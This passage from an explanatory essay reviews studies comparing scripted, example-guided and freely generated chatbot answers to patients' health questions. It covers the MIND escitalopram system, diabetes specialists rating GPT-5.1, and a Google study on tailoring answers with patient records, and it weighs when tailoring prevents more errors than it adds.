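Pooled results don't settle whether chatbots work better with scripted or generated replies. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, combined 15 studies. Rule-based chatbots reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.51. The estimated reduction for language models was 0.41, but the range of −0.73 to 1.55 includes both considerable harm and a very large benefit. A review of chatbots for adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, also found that the effect of generated replies was uncertain. The most reliable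 effect in that review came from retrieval-based chatbots, which typically choose from stored replies.

### Diabetes specialists rate GPT-5.1 and each other

Judging medical advice takes a specialist, whereas Woebot's users could say for themselves whether it had understood them. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) used 12 cases, each combining a real glucose sensor record with an invented patient. Six senior UK diabetes specialists each answered 12 questions on each of two cases, writing as they would to a patient. GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions, using the patient's description, the sensor data and two short passages retrieved from guidelines and other reference material.

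Three specialists then rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5, and none rated their own. The model's answers averaged 4.37 and the specialists' 3.58. The gap was widest for empathy (4.37 against 3.30) and narrowest for following guidelines (4.31 against 3.82). The model also scored higher for using details of the case (4.25 against 3.38), so colleagues often found even the doctors' replies to a single patient rather general.

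The model's answers averaged 211 words, while the specialists' averaged 73, even though the specialists had been advised to write 150 to 250. Guo, Lai and colleagues found no sign that length explained the difference in quality, but that is hard to establish when one set of answers is almost three times as long as the other. Raters correctly identified the source in 81% of ratings, so their views about AI could have raised or lowered the scores.

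Raters had a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each side, or 0.7%. With so few cases, each true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%. The risks could also differ despite the equal rates, since 20 of the 23 optional comments explaining safety flags were about the model's answers. Thirteen of those 20 were about who qualifies for GLP-1 drugs under the NHS's body mass index rules. Such advice can be reasonable in general but wrong where the patient lives, like one hospital's fasting rule applied at another.

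Specialists also disagreed widely about accuracy, with agreement of 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had told the model not to recommend starting a drug or changing a dose, which kept the riskiest advice out of the comparison.

No patient read these answers, and nobody measured whether they would improve anyone's blood sugar or make it dangerously low. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients scored ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from institutions' websites. They rated satisfaction, clarity, trust and reassurance, and a wrong answer can score well on all four.

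### Approved answers as examples for new ones

A service can also reuse vetted answers by showing them to a model as examples. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026) describes MIND, a system built this way to answer questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. MIND uses retrieval-augmented generation with patient information from seven organisations, including the American Psychiatric Association. The prompt also contains clinician-approved answers, and a small model writes a new answer in a similar manner. The examples don't change the model, so a clinic can replace them at any time.

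Putting clinician-approved answers in the prompt as examples, as MIND does, lies between verbatim reuse and free generation. The examples mainly show the model what a good answer looks like, including when to send the patient to a doctor, whereas CataractBot takes facts from its stored answers, such as how long to wait before washing one's hair. A few examples can therefore influence every reply. At five minutes each, ten examples would take a clinician 50 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for a library of 200 answers. However, the clinician's approval doesn't cover the new text, and a model might copy a detail such as a dose from an example into a reply where it is wrong.

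MIND answered 38 of 50 common questions and replied to the other 12 that it had no answer. One of the 12 was whether escitalopram would change the patient's personality. Ten psychiatrists compared the 38 answers with ChatGPT's:

| Share of ratings | MIND | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| Complete | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Safe | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Preferred | 42.4% | 57.6% |

MIND's answers were nearly twice as long, which probably explains why they were more complete and gave the psychiatrists more to disagree with. The answers date from mid-2025. Hish and colleagues did not test MIND without the examples, so it is unknown whether the examples helped.

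An automated marker scored MIND a full point higher than ChatGPT for accuracy (3.97 against 2.97 out of 5), whereas the psychiatrists rated ChatGPT slightly higher. The averages and their tiny spread imply that the marker gave 37 of MIND's 38 answers a 4 and 37 of ChatGPT's a 3. A marker that gives nearly every answer from one system the same score is probably reacting to style or length.

One of MIND's replies shows both the appeal and the danger of a tailored answer. The question concerned a 65-year-old father with depression, mild Alzheimer's disease and heart disease who took donepezil, aspirin and atorvastatin. The reply included relevant warnings that escitalopram can increase bleeding when taken with aspirin and can lower sodium in older people. It also included the reassurance that there was "no specific contraindication" with his other drugs. But Hish and colleagues report that MIND's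 documents generally did not contain the answers to questions about drug interactions, so the reassurance may mean only that the documents didn't mention a problem.

### Safe as text, unsafe for the patient

A generic answer can pass review and still harm a patient. Advice to fast or lift weights is fine for most adults but risky for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, looked for such cases in 5,657 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated ChatGPT's replies twice, first on their own and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk once the judge saw the profile. Far fewer changed in the other direction, and ratings worsened most for fitness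 advice.

*Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), had found a similar effect with invented users. An AI judge scored the same answers 5 out of 7 for safety when it had no information about the user and 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of chronic illness, poverty and isolation. For users with few such problems, the scores stayed the same or rose. A generic answer may therefore suit most patients but not the most vulnerable.

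The size of these effects is uncertain. A judge given a list of someone's illnesses has more dangers to look for, and the psychiatry study shows that an automated grader can differ greatly from doctors in its ratings. Neither study followed anyone to see whether harm occurred.

Generic answers can also be too vague to act on. Writers add warnings to cover every exception until the text amounts to "ask your doctor", advice that the surgeons at Sankara kept deleting.

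### The same question with and without the patient's record

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, comes closest to directly testing generic against tailored answers. It matched 2,257 health questions with anonymised US patient records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question three times, once without the record, once with a summary of about 270 words listing age, sex, conditions and medication, and once with the full notes, which averaged almost 13,000 words. Clinicians who could see the full record then rated the answers to 95 of the questions.

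On a scale from −1 to 1, the generic answers averaged 0.13 for helpfulness, those based on the summary 0.53, and those based on the full notes 0.49. For a question about what a fast heartbeat means, the generic answer listed possible causes, while the tailored one described the patient's fast heartbeat as long-standing and possibly connected to her weight loss and fatigue. The clinicians found no significant difference in safety or accuracy, on which the generic answers already scored well.

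The summary was as useful to these clinicians as the full notes. That is encouraging for a service with limited access to records, because software needs the same details (age, conditions and medication) to choose between stored answers.

Using patients' records also introduced errors. The model invented chart details, as inbox drafts sometimes do, and confused when events had happened. An automated rater flagged timing errors in 69 answers based on the summary and 162 based on the full notes. In one case, the model answered a question about caring for a biopsy wound as if it referred to a biopsy from three years earlier. When a patient asked about mammogram results that weren't in the summary, the model made some up. With the full notes, it correctly identified the results as missing.

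Other answers relied too heavily on the patient's record. When the model was asked how to treat red skin, its answer covered only conditions the patient already had, which a clinician judged potentially harmful. A generic answer would probably have listed more causes. Sayres and colleagues had a second model revise the flagged answers, which removed 98% of the errors about time. However, the same automated rater judged the revisions, so any errors it couldn't detect would have remained.

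This experiment compared two kinds of generated text and involved no patients. No published trial seems to have given some patients a vetted generic answer and others a tailored one, then tracked their outcomes. The Limbic trial comes closest, but it tested a therapy course, not answers to patients' questions.

### When tailoring prevents more errors than it adds

Suppose a generic answer is wrong for a share *g* of the patients who receive it. Tailoring corrects a share *r* of those cases and introduces a new error into a share *v* of all answers. It reduces the number of wrong answers only if

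g × r > v.

If the generic answer fails 20 patients in 1,000 and tailoring corrects 80% of those cases, tailoring prevents 16 wrong answers. If the model invents or misuses a fact in 1% of its answers, it adds 10 wrong answers, leaving 6 fewer overall. At 2% it adds 20, leaving 4 more than the generic answer would have given. For a question about the hospital's phone number, the generic answer's failure rate, *g*, is practically zero, so tailoring can only add errors.

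A clinician can also catch a generic answer that doesn't suit a patient more easily than an invented fact, because whoever approves the answer can work out in advance which patients to exclude. Invented facts can turn up anywhere, so the clinician has to check each answer against the patient's record to find them.

Tailoring an answer depends on having the right facts about the patient, and patients often leave them out. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either those that people said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the safety gap. A service can instead ask patients for the missing facts. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated an AI that first asked about their circumstances as more helpful and relevant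 than one that didn't, and that they accepted waiting several turns for the answer.

A tailored answer doesn't have to be freely generated. MomConnect could choose between approved cards by week of pregnancy, and software can fill a number into an approved sentence. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a diabetes app, UpDoc, that tailors insulin doses to each patient. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model talks to the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan that the patient's own doctor has set.
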